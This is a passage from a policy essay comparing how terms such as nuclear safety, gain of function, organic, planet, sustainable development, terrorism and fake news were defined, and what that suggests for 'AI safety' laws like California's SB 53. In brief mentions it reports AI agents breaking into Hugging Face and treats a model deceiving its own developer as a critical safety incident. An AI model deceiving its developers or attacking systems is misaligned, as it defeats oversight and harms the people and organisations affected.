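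Older laws still apply where these texts don't. The poisoner is a murderer in every state, and the victims' families could try to sue the company. New York's act doesn't affect such rights, because its duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that lawyers sued OpenAI under a California computer fraud law after the attack on Hugging Face. If that attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, it would be a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

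### What lists and numbers gain and lose

A law that sets a numerical threshold, such as a number of deaths, is easier to obey and enforce than one that requires a model to be "safe", which a company's lawyers may dispute for years. But courts would still have to decide what counts as "expert-level" help and whether a model contributed "materially" to a death.

Listing harms and setting numerical thresholds may also win votes from legislators who disagree about the word "safety", because they can vote to reduce the risk of mass poisoning without having any view on what AI safety is. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none (California Legislature, 2025), but that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and the computing cluster. The final vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, had also listed harms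 and set thresholds, so SB 53 probably succeeded less because of its definitions than because it mainly required companies to produce plans and reports.

Any threshold also excludes harms just below it. An attack that kills exactly 50 people doesn't meet California's threshold of more than 50. The number is also arbitrary. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly set it at 100. The lower figure covers more incidents, but the drafters could have defended 20 or 200 equally well.

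Numerical thresholds also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may one day be as dangerous as those SB 53 now covers. California's legislature wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's technology department can recommend a new scope, but the legislature has to adopt it. In Europe, the Commission can change the computing threshold on its own, and can add a model below the threshold to those covered.

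## What happened to terms that an authority split or defined?

The laws on AI are too recent to show how an official definition ages, but some definitions in other fields have been used for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides nuclear dangers among three words. American officials defined "organic" food, and astronomers defined "planet". The US government has also tried several times, with less success, to define a risky kind of research on viruses and bacteria.

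### Accidents, thieves and governments

The IAEA, whose members are governments, treats a burst pipe that overheats a reactor as a problem of nuclear safety. It treats a gang stealing plutonium as a problem of nuclear security, and a government secretly using its own plutonium to build a bomb, after promising not to, as a problem for safeguards.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so as to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or unauthorised acts that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it. The agency leaves the spread of nuclear weapons out of its safety standards and security guidance. Its inspectors address the spread of weapons under safeguards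 agreements, by checking that governments have declared all the nuclear material the agreements cover.

This division developed gradually. The safety standards came from four programmes, each of which began with its own vocabulary. Guidance on physically protecting nuclear material started in 1975 and expanded after the agency adopted its first security plan in 2002. The agency published a safety glossary in 2007 but did not add security terms until 2022. Specialists had worked in separate fields for decades before they shared a glossary. They mostly wanted to avoid misunderstandings, whereas people who argue about "AI safety" often want to keep the term for themselves.

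The IAEA still says in its glossary that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security, because security concerns intentional acts while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause". Sabotage that releases radiation therefore involves both. The IAEA also gives four definitions of "nuclear facility" and advises against using three of them outside the treaties they come from. "Safeguards" has a second meaning in the United States, where regulators use it for the guards, barriers and stock-keeping at domestic sites, according to the entry *Safeguards* in the US nuclear regulator's glossary.

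Imprecise headings cause less trouble when the rules under them are precise. For example, two kilograms or more of plutonium that has not been in a reactor belongs in the highest security category, and 600 grams belongs in the next one down. Officials who disagree about the meaning of "security" can still agree on how closely to guard the plutonium by weighing it.

### When safety helps the attacker

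Safety, security and safeguards have separate names, but their goals can still conflict. If engineers publish a finding that the failure of one pump would overheat a reactor's fuel, other power stations can fix the fault, but a saboteur learns which pump to attack. Safety specialists also want plenty of emergency exits, while security specialists want few ways in. Safeguards inspectors need to know how much nuclear material a site holds and where it is, but the same information would help a thief.

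Used nuclear fuel can be so radioactive that anyone standing next to it would receive a fatal dose within hours, which makes it hard to steal. The IAEA lets governments lower the security category of some fuel by one level while its radiation stays above a set limit. As the radiation falls, the fuel becomes less dangerous to workers, which also makes it easier to steal.

IAEA's *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* accepts that safety, security and safeguards measures may conflict, and calls for equal consideration of all three from the outset. IAEA's *New Publication* announced that the agency's separate advisory groups for safety and security had written a joint report on where the two fields meet. Having two groups makes it harder for either goal to be dropped without anyone noticing, because somebody has the job of defending each.

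AI developers face the same choice about whether to publish a model's weaknesses. The proposed split between AI safety and AI security leaves no term for an owner's misuse of a working system. The nuclear field uses "safeguards" for measures against a similar danger, the misuse of nuclear material by its lawful owner.

But inspectors can't weigh an AI model, as they can nuclear material, to find out what its owner might do with it. Nuclear specialists can also sort dangers by intent more easily, because reactors don't plan attacks, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

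### "Gain of function" and its replacements

An organism gains a function when a genetic change gives it a new or stronger ability. Bacteria altered to produce insulin are a harmless example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the phrase "gain of function" became common in public debate in 2011, when people applied it to two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Supporters of such research think it helps scientists prepare vaccines for viruses that might evolve naturally. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

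In October 2014 the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. A branch of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

In 2017, officials replaced the pause with a review of research expected to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". This category was much narrower than "gain of function" because it left out insulin-producing bacteria and most laboratory work on disease. Only the Department of Health and Human Services set up the review.

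The narrower term did not end the arguments. In NIH-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, scientists took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat virus. The altered viruses could infect human cells. Some critics said that the 2014 pause should have stopped this work and that officials should later have reviewed it under the 2017 rules. Others replied that the original bat virus could infect human cells too, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 rules applied.

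In a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused the government scientist Anthony Fauci of lying when he denied that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci answered that qualified staff had judged the work not to be gain-of-function research. Both men knew what the scientists had done to the virus, so part of their dispute was about what the term meant. The meaning still mattered, because both a funding rule and the accusation of lying depended on it.

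A narrow definition can also miss an unforeseen danger. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads so easily that it has killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that in 2022 the government's advisers proposed extending reviews beyond research on pathogens with a high death rate.

### The old phrase returns

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a new policy on pathogen experiments. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the policy avoided "gain of function" because the term was somewhat vague, and used "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead. To qualify, a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause at least moderate disease. An experiment also had to have made it more transmissible, more harmful or better able to overcome existing immunity, enough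 that it might seriously threaten public health or national security. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In his executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), he revived the old phrase as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and accused the previous administration of allowing such work with too little oversight.

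The order covered research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including making a microbe more harmful or easier to spread, weakening a vaccine's effect on it, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Several experts thought this wording was vague and too broad, according to a second article from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

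Trump had given officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, widened the definition again to include research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody intends it. The policy also extended one of the order's outcomes, making people more susceptible to a disease, to cover animals and plants.

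The government will not fund research that meets the definition. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is work that "could potentially" have one of the outcomes. The government may fund it if a single national review body finds that it doesn't meet the full definition. A scientist's grant may therefore depend on whether the body finds a substantial risk of those outcomes or only a possibility. Scientists who fail to report unexpected results that meet the definition can lose federal money for up to five years.

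A scientist might expose tuberculosis bacteria to a drug to learn how they become resistant. The 2014 pause did not cover this work because it applied only to three kinds of virus. The 2026 definition includes making a microbe resist a useful treatment, so whether it covers her project depends on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, and losses of agricultural trade. She might reasonably think her experiment would cause neither, but she can't prove that in advance.

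Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new American rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial") reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. All 40 remained paused under the new policy.

The policy turns "complex and subjective policies" into "a single, clear standard", according to a web page of the same title from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies. Lipsitch disagrees, though he supports tighter control. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology also objected to the broad categories. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight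 of foreign collaboration* that he would rather invest in safe laboratories than risk banning research that prevents illness.

Funding agencies were supposed to explain the rules to universities by mid-November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes a notice from 16 November, still advised universities to watch for the guidance. Twelve years after the first pause, the definition was longer, but scientists still could not be sure which experiments it covered.

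The gain-of-function case resembles "AI safety" more than the nuclear one does. "Gain of function" began as a specialist term and became an accusation, and a new government reversed its predecessor's choice of words. In both fields, officials have to judge harm that hasn't happened yet. But opponents of gain-of-function research mostly want to prevent the same thing, a man-made epidemic, so the phrase never had to cover goals as different as fair lending and human survival.

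### Organic food

By the 1940s, American farmers were using "organic" to describe growing food without synthetic fertilisers and pesticides. For many of them it also meant caring for the soil, and for some it meant small farms that sold to their neighbours. States and private certifiers later wrote different standards, so shoppers could not be sure what the label meant. In 1990 Congress told the Department of Agriculture to write a national standard.

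The department's first draft, in 1997, did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or the use of sewage sludge as fertiliser. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and excluded all three. The final rule, which took effect in October 2002, requires farmers to keep prohibited substances off their land for three years before an organic harvest. Food labelled simply "organic" must contain at least 95% organic ingredients. Accredited certifiers inspect all but the smallest farms every year.

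When the US Department of Agriculture announced its rule defining organic food in 2000, Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman called the label a marketing tool and said it was "not a statement about food safety". The department did not try to decide whether organic food was better, so people who thought it was healthier and people who thought it was a waste of money could accept the same definition.

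A common definition made trade easier. In 2012 the United States and the European Union agreed to accept each other's organic certificates for most products, so an exporter no longer needed two. They made exceptions where their rules differed, for example on antibiotics. According to the Organic Trade Association, American sales of organic food grew from about $8.6 billion in 2002 to more than $60 billion in 2022. Sales were already growing fast before 2002, so the definition can't explain all of that growth.

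It also gave prosecutors a rule to enforce. In 2019 a judge sentenced Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, to ten years in prison for leading a scheme that sold at least $142 million of grain as organic, although most of it was not. But a trusted label also makes fraud more profitable, and Constant's scheme ran for years despite the inspections. In 2024 new rules finally required certificates for all organic imports and certification for most of the traders who handle organic food between the farm and the shop.

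Some growers came to feel that "organic" no longer described what they did. In 2005 Arthur Harvey, who grew blueberries in Maine, persuaded a court that the law did not allow many of the synthetic ingredients the department permitted in processed organic food. Congress changed the law later that year to allow them. The next big dispute was over hydroponics, the growing of plants in water and nutrients instead of soil. In 2017 the department's advisory board rejected a ban on organic hydroponics by eight votes to seven. Angry farmers started the Real Organic Project, whose additional label requires crops to grow in the ground.

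The department could check whether a farmer had used a banned pesticide much more easily than whether he farmed in the right spirit. An official "safe AI" label might develop in the same way. Companies would learn to pass the listed tests, and researchers who feared extinction might decide, as these growers did, to add another adjective to the term. The comparison is limited because a shopper who distrusts the organic label can buy something else, while nobody can opt out of a catastrophe and few job applicants can choose which hiring software assesses them.

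### Planet

Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until the discovery of Eris, announced in 2005, forced them to adopt one. Eris orbits the Sun beyond Neptune and seemed to be bigger than Pluto, so either it was the tenth planet, with more likely to follow, or Pluto's status was in doubt. A committee of the International Astronomical Union first suggested counting any round body that orbits a star and is neither a star nor a moon. That would have immediately brought the number of planets to twelve, including Pluto's largest companion.

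Members rejected this and, in Prague on 24 August 2006, adopted a stricter definition. A planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because many other icy bodies share its region, so it became a "dwarf planet".

According to the usual count, 424 astronomers voted, fewer than 5% of the union's roughly 9,000 members. Within days about 300 scientists had signed a petition rejecting the result. Some said that even Earth had not cleared its neighbourhood, since asteroids cross its orbit. The astronomer Steven Soter replied that Earth has about 1.7 million times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, by his calculation, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of everything else in its zone. The definition's wording is vague, but it leaves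 no borderline cases among known solar system bodies.

Many scientists who study the surfaces and interiors of these bodies still define a planet as any round body too small to be a star, which gives the solar system more than a hundred planets, including the Moon. This definition suits geologists, because Pluto has mountains and glaciers regardless of what else is near its orbit, while the union's suits people who study how orbits develop. In 2024 Jean-Luc Margot and two colleagues proposed replacing the union's clearing condition with a minimum mass and extending the definition to planets that orbit other stars.

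Schoolbooks changed to eight planets anyway. Their publishers needed one answer, and astronomers had long relied on the International Astronomical Union to approve names for objects in space. Specialists could ignore the vote with few consequences, because no law or grant programme depended on it. NASA's spacecraft to Pluto, launched seven months before the vote, completed its mission as planned. "Planet" is therefore the least useful comparison for "AI safety", which affects money and legal powers. But it shows that the public can adopt an official definition while experts use a different one in their own work.

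### Why three of the definitions lasted

The nuclear, organic and planet definitions came from bodies that people already accepted, or had strong reasons to accept. Their acceptance did not require everyone to have a vote, as the turnout in Prague shows. The White House has at least as much power as any of these bodies, but its definitions of risky research depend on who is president.

| Term | Who decided | What somebody can check | Separate institutions | What people still dispute |
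|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety, security and safeguards | IAEA and its member governments | The amount and type of nuclear material | Separate standards and advisers, with inspectors for safeguards | What to publish and what to keep secret |
| Gain of function | Successive US administrations | Little before an experiment, because the test is its possible effects | One review body since the 2026 policy | Which experiments are too dangerous |
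| Organic | Congress and the Department of Agriculture | Records, ingredients and banned substances | Accredited certifiers, separate from food-safety inspectors | Whether crops need soil |
| Planet | International Astronomical Union | Orbit, shape and the mass of nearby bodies | None | Whether orbits should matter |

The definitions that lasted also set criteria people could check. An inspector can visit a farm or weigh plutonium, and an astronomer can estimate a planet's mass. Reviewers of gain-of-function research have to rely on their judgement because they can't inspect an experiment's future consequences. "Catastrophic risk" in the new American AI laws has the same weakness. The amount of computing used to train a model is easier to check but a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

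Separate institutions seem to matter most when a word brings money or power. Astronomers didn't need a separate organisation for dwarf planets, since the same people could study both planets and dwarf planets. In nuclear work, an agency that dealt only with theft might neglect burst pipes. Organic certifiers can do their job without deciding whether food is safe to eat, because other officials do that. By contrast, the American pathogen policy defines "biosafety" as preventing accidental harm and "biosecurity" as preventing theft and misuse, but has the same body review both.

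Four cases are too few to prove that these features made the definitions last. The successful definitions may have been easier to establish, since the meaning of "planet", for example, has little bearing on American elections. A government could copy the institutions from the nuclear case by setting up separate offices for AI accidents, AI attacks and discriminatory software, but it would still need tests that all sides trusted.

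## What happened to terms that were left vague or given up?

Governments have set targets for sustainable development and made treaties against terrorism without agreeing on what either term means. The British government stopped using "fake news" because its meaning had become too confused, but people soon argued over the words that replaced it.

### Why rich and poor countries could sign the same text

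When governments met in Stockholm in 1972 to discuss the environment, rich countries worried mainly about pollution. Many poor countries worried more about poverty and suspected that environmental rules would keep them from building the industries that had made other countries rich.

In 1987 the United Nations' World Commission on Environment and Development, led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, published *Our Common Future*. The report defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". It gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor, but also recognised that technology and social organisation limit how far the environment can meet people's needs. A government that wanted growth could quote the part about the poor, and one that wanted to protect forests could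 quote the part about limits. The commission expected this, and wrote that "Interpretations will vary".

In Rio de Janeiro in 1992, more than 170 governments adopted a declaration that affirmed a "right to development" and made environmental protection part of development. The United States joined them but put on record that it still opposed any such right. It also denied that the declaration's mention of rich countries' special responsibility created any legal obligation. Poor countries could therefore believe they had won a right, even though the United States believed it had conceded nothing.

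Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, had described this kind of vagueness in 1984 as strategic ambiguity, meaning that people leave something unclear because doing so serves their goals. A boundary object, by contrast, may be loose without anyone intending it. Eisenberg rejected the usual advice to be as clear as possible, because members of an organisation have several goals that often conflict. He thought ambiguity could produce "unified diversity", in which people support one statement for different reasons. It could also make change easier, since people can reinterpret a vague goal without abandoning it.

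Eisenberg also thought ambiguity helps people who already have power keep it. Listeners fill the gaps in a vague statement based on what they think of the speaker, and the speaker can later deny an inconvenient reading. A 1996 case study of a small design company, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, questioned whether ambiguity encourages many viewpoints, because employees may not feel free to challenge their managers' interpretation.

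Unity that depends on ambiguity may not last. Ambiguity let groups in one organisation act together, but Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple strategic goals*, found that the groups kept moving between their own interests and other people's without ever settling on a common interest.

Vagueness can also be useful in one document and harmful in another. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018) describes a cooperative whose vague bylaws let members reinterpret its goals and make the changes it needed to pay its debts. But its vague job descriptions left people in key positions unable to do their work and led to a crisis. By the same reasoning, the term "AI safety" is less risky in the title of a summit than in instructions to an inspector.

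### From an empty phrase to numbered goals

Critics soon complained that "sustainable development" could mean anything. In 1991 the environmental researcher Sharachchandra Lélé called it a "metafix" that would unite everyone from the profit-minded industrialist to the subsistence farmer. An introduction to the commission's text, *Towards Sustainable Development*, called it a "catch-phrase" that industrial developers and environmentalists often used to mean different things.

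The vagueness hid a disagreement. Suppose a country cuts down an old forest and spends the money on schools. Supporters of "weak" sustainability would accept this if the schools were worth at least as much to future generations as the forest. Supporters of "strong" sustainability think that some parts of nature have no substitute. The Brundtland definition doesn't settle the disagreement. The economist Wilfred Beckerman argued in 1994 that neither version was useful. He thought that the strong version was immoral because it would put nature ahead of people in desperate poverty, and that the weak version added nothing to the ordinary economic aim of making people better off over time.

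In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets, without resolving this argument. Statisticians then chose more than 230 indicators to measure progress. One target is to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth to fewer than 70 per 100,000 live births worldwide by 2030. Health officials can work towards this without any theory of sustainability. In 2025 the United Nations reported that about 18% of the targets it could assess had gone backwards since 2015, which nobody could have shown from the Brundtland definition alone.

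Numerical targets did not remove the conflicts between goals. A coal-fired power station may bring electricity to poor villages while worsening climate change, and neither goal ranks above the other. Some targets also repeat the original vagueness, such as the one calling for "sustainable management" of natural resources.

The Sustainable Development Goals also did not keep every government's support, despite the numbers. The United States announced in March 2025 that it rejected them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* records that the United States voted against a resolution on terrorism in July 2026, partly because the text mentioned the 2030 Agenda, which contains the goals.

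Like "sustainable development", "AI safety" is a respected phrase that people with different priorities can support. Numbered goals like those for sustainable development might suit some of its uses too. A regulator could count wrongly rejected loan applications or successful attacks on AI models, but has no equivalent count for human extinction. The two terms differ in how much their users need each other. Rich countries wanted poor ones to protect their forests, and poor countries wanted money and room for economic growth, so both had reason to keep talking. A researcher trying to control superintelligence needs much less from a campaigner against biased lending.

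### Treaties against terrorism that avoid the word

Governments have been trying to define terrorism since the 1920s. Saul argues in *Defining Terrorism in International Law* (2021) that the obstacle is mainly political. Lawyers now broadly agree that terrorism means violent crimes meant to frighten the public, or to force the hand of a government or an international body. But governments still disagree about whether people fighting a foreign occupation, or a state's own forces, can count as terrorists.

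An early attempt to define terrorism followed the murder of King Alexander of Yugoslavia in France in 1934. Italian courts considered the crime political and refused to hand over suspects. The League of Nations then wrote a convention that defined terrorism as criminal acts against a state intended to create "a state of terror", which is circular. Only the British government of India ratified it, and it never came into force.

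The United Nations tried again to define terrorism after Palestinian militants attacked Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in 1972. Its committee argued until 1979 without agreeing on what terrorism was, what caused it or what to do about it.

Meanwhile, governments made treaties against particular acts, such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and, later, bombing public places. There are now 19 of these treaties, and most don't use the word "terrorism". They typically require a government to make the act a crime, to claim the power to try people for it even if they committed it abroad, and either to prosecute a suspect or to send them to a country that will. If a hijacker lands in a country that sympathises with his cause, its officials only have to accept that he hijacked an aeroplane, not that he is a terrorist.

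A 1999 treaty comes closest to a general definition of terrorism. It covers any act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government to do something, but only for the purpose of banning the financing of such acts.

Treaties that name specific terrorist acts leave gaps, because governments usually write them after someone has used a new method. Saul points out that none of these treaties covers attacks with small arms, such as the 2008 Mumbai attack, although this is among the most common methods.

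A comprehensive convention on terrorism would fill such gaps. Governments began negotiating one in 1999, based on an Indian proposal, and by 2002 they had agreed on most of its 27 articles, including the definition. They have disagreed ever since about the exceptions. The draft exempts soldiers on official duty in peacetime if other international law "governs" their actions. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim countries, would exempt them only if they obey that law. Soldiers who shot at an unarmed crowd to frighten a population would be exempt under the draft but could be terrorists under the alternative.

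Another part of the dispute may be about wording. The draft treaty exempts the "armed forces" in a war, and some governments fear that this means only state armies. Saul replies that the law of war already uses the term for rebel forces too, so adding a sentence to the treaty to say so would remove the doubt.

Talks on the convention continue. According to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, a working group met twice in the autumn of 2025, which led to a recommendation to set up another in 2026. India was still calling for the convention that October, The New Indian Express reported in *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026).

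### What the missing definition cost

Leaving terrorism undefined did little legal harm while no international duty depended on the word. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every country to make terrorism a serious crime without defining it, so each government could write its own definition. Saul notes that Saudi Arabia's definition covered violations of honour and Egypt's covered public disorder.

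Vague definitions of terrorism helped governments that wanted to punish their opponents. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Defining terrorism* (2026) calls such definitions one of the most common sources of human rights violations in counter-terrorism. Differences between countries' definitions also made it harder to bring terrorists to trial. Many countries will extradite a suspect only if the act is also a crime under their own law, so a suspect who flees to a country that defines terrorism differently may escape both extradition and trial.

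Saul, now the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed a narrow definition of terrorism in January 2026 (summarised in Fuhrer 2026, *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights*). It covers only crimes that intentionally cause death or serious injury, or involve taking hostages. The criminal must also intend to terrorise the public or to unduly compel a government or an international organisation, and have a political or ideological purpose. Saul leaves out religious motives because including them stigmatises religious groups. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which thanks him for his guidance, keeps religious purposes in its own proposal.

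Most delegations welcomed the idea of a precise definition of terrorism, but several wanted it to support their side of a conflict. Algeria's representative recalled that others had once called his country's liberation movement terrorist. Iran's representative argued that recent attacks on Iran fitted Saul's criteria. Some campaign groups thought a better definition would not be enough, because counter-terrorism laws were designed to avoid fair trials.

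California's SB 53 names particular dangers from AI instead of defining "safety", roughly as the treaties did with terrorism. But governments could write a treaty on hijacking after the first hijackings, while a law written after an AI catastrophe might be too late. The Security Council's order also shows the danger of giving legal force to an undefined word. If a treaty required every country to keep AI "safe" but let each government decide what that meant, an authoritarian government could treat criticism of its leaders as a safety failure.

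### Should people stop saying "fake news"?

In the 1890s, "fake news" meant news that was fake. It later referred to satirical television programmes, and then to websites that invented stories for advertising money. By the 2016 American election, some people used it for almost any bad information. The journalist Craig Silverman, who helped popularise the phrase, wrote that it ended for him on 11 January 2017, when Donald Trump redefined it to mean news reports he didn't like.

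In *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote advised academics and journalists to stop using "fake news" and "post-truth", though he did not propose a ban. He argued first that the terms have no stable meaning. People disagree about whether "fake news" includes satire, true stories spread maliciously, or a private message from one person, and nobody can say what "post-truth" covers without knowing when the "post-truth era" began. Second, he considered the terms unnecessary because English already has "lie", "misleading", "biased" and "propaganda". Third, he argued that people use the terms as propaganda. Someone who calls a CNN story fake news is insulting CNN and telling listeners not to trust it, often without showing that anything in the story is false.

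Brown (2019), in *“Fake News” and Conceptual Ethics*, defended "fake news" against each charge. He wrote that people also disagree about the meaning of "socialist" and "manipulative" but go on using both words. He thought experts were beginning to agree that fake news imitates real journalism, a feature that "lie" and "propaganda" don't capture. He also found a tension in Habgood-Coote's argument, because it is hard to show that a term duplicates others if it has no clear meaning to compare. To the charge that the term serves as propaganda, he replied that any politically charged word can be misused. Someone who calls himself a feminist may seem to think women are superior to men, but that doesn't mean he should give up the word. Brown saw no evidence that careful academic articles on fake news make the public distrust newspapers.

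Pepp, Michaelson and Sterken (2019) define fake news as stories that were not produced by standard journalistic practice but that people treat as if they had been. They also replied to Habgood-Coote directly, in *Why we should keep talking about fake news* (2019). Their definition supports Brown's claim that experts were starting to agree about imitation, but the agreement was incomplete, because one of the definitions Brown relied on requires an intention to deceive and theirs does not.

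Habgood-Coote answered in *Fake News, Conceptual Engineering, and Linguistic Resistance*. He conceded that having a synonym is only a weak reason to drop a word. He also separated his case into two arguments, that confusing terms should be kept out of serious discussion unless people need them, and that terms that do political harm shouldn't be used at all, even in jokes. He added that we can compare a meaningless term with others by asking what people are trying to say with it.

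Brown is right that scholars can avoid confusion by defining "fake news" at the start of an article. Politicians seldom define it, and some use it in laws. In 2018 Malaysia's parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison, to spread "fake news", which it defined as anything wholly or partly false. A court soon convicted a Danish visitor who had complained in a video about how slowly the police responded to a shooting. After a change of government, parliament repealed the law in 2019. Laws like this support the argument in *The Trouble With 'Fake News'* (Coady 2019) that the term threatens democracy more than fake news does, because its real function is to restrict speech in the interests of the powerful.

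### "Misinformation" meets the same objection

A committee of the British House of Commons began an inquiry into fake news in January 2017. Its opening questions, reproduced in Inforrm's *Select Committee Inquiry into “Fake News”* (2017), included what fake news was and where legitimate but biased comment turns into propaganda. In July 2018 the committee advised the government to reject the term "fake news" and agree on definitions of "misinformation" and "disinformation" instead. The government accepted this advice and used "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to deceive and "misinformation" for those spread by mistake. The committee itself kept "fake news", in quotation marks, in the titles of its reports.

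The new words were clearer, but somebody still had to decide which claims were false. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the Covid virus was man-made, treating an open question as settled. It stopped three months later, after President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to look into whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

By 2022 many American conservatives regarded "misinformation" as an excuse for censorship. That April the Biden administration announced a Disinformation Governance Board in the Department of Homeland Security. Critics compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, and the department suspended it within weeks. In an order signed on his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump accused the previous government of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. Three months later the National Science Foundation, which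 funds much American research, cancelled grants for studies of misinformation.

"Misinformation" drew the same objection that Coady had made to "fake news", the term it replaced. Its critics understood the word but objected to officials and companies judging what the public may read, and they would have objected under any name. Renaming companies' hate speech filters could have a similar result, since people who consider AI safety a form of censorship oppose the filtering itself. But people who gave up "AI safety" would lose more than those who gave up "fake news", because "AI safety" is still praise to most people, while "fake news" was always an insult.

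### All seven terms compared

| Term | Who could decide | What people can measure | Who gained from confusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety, security and safeguards | IAEA and its members | Radiation and nuclear material | Hardly anyone | Separate terms that lasted |
| Organic | Congress and the Department of Agriculture | Banned substances and ingredients | Sellers with loose standards | A legal definition that lasted |
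| Planet | International Astronomical Union | Orbits and masses | Nobody | Most of the public adopted the definition |
| Gain of function | Whichever administration was in power | Little before an experiment | Politicians on both sides of the Covid dispute | Repeated redefinition |
| Sustainable development | UN members, by agreement | Poverty, deaths and pollution | Governments and companies that wanted credit for it | A vague term with numbered goals |
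| Terrorism | UN members, by agreement | Deaths, but not whether a cause is just | Governments that punish dissent or protect allies | Treaties on particular acts |
| Fake news | Nobody | Whether some stories are false | Politicians who disliked their coverage | Partly replaced by other disputed words |

Measuring a harm isn't enough to settle what a word means. People can count the dead after a bombing and still disagree about whether the bombers were terrorists or soldiers in a just war. Measurement worked better for sustainable development because everyone agreed that women dying in childbirth was bad.

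The outcome also depends on whether the people who gain from confusion can block a definition. Before the American government defined "organic", sellers with loose standards could profit from the reputation of stricter farmers, but Congress had the power to impose a definition on them. Governments that benefit from a vague idea of terrorism can reject a definition, because a treaty binds only those that accept it. A parliamentary committee could advise British ministers to stop saying "fake news", but it had no influence over Trump.

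A legislature can define what companies must do before they call a model safe, even if some of them profit from loose claims. A worldwide definition of "AI safety" would need the consent of governments that may prefer not to commit to one. Neither a law nor a treaty would stop a politician from using the phrase as an insult.
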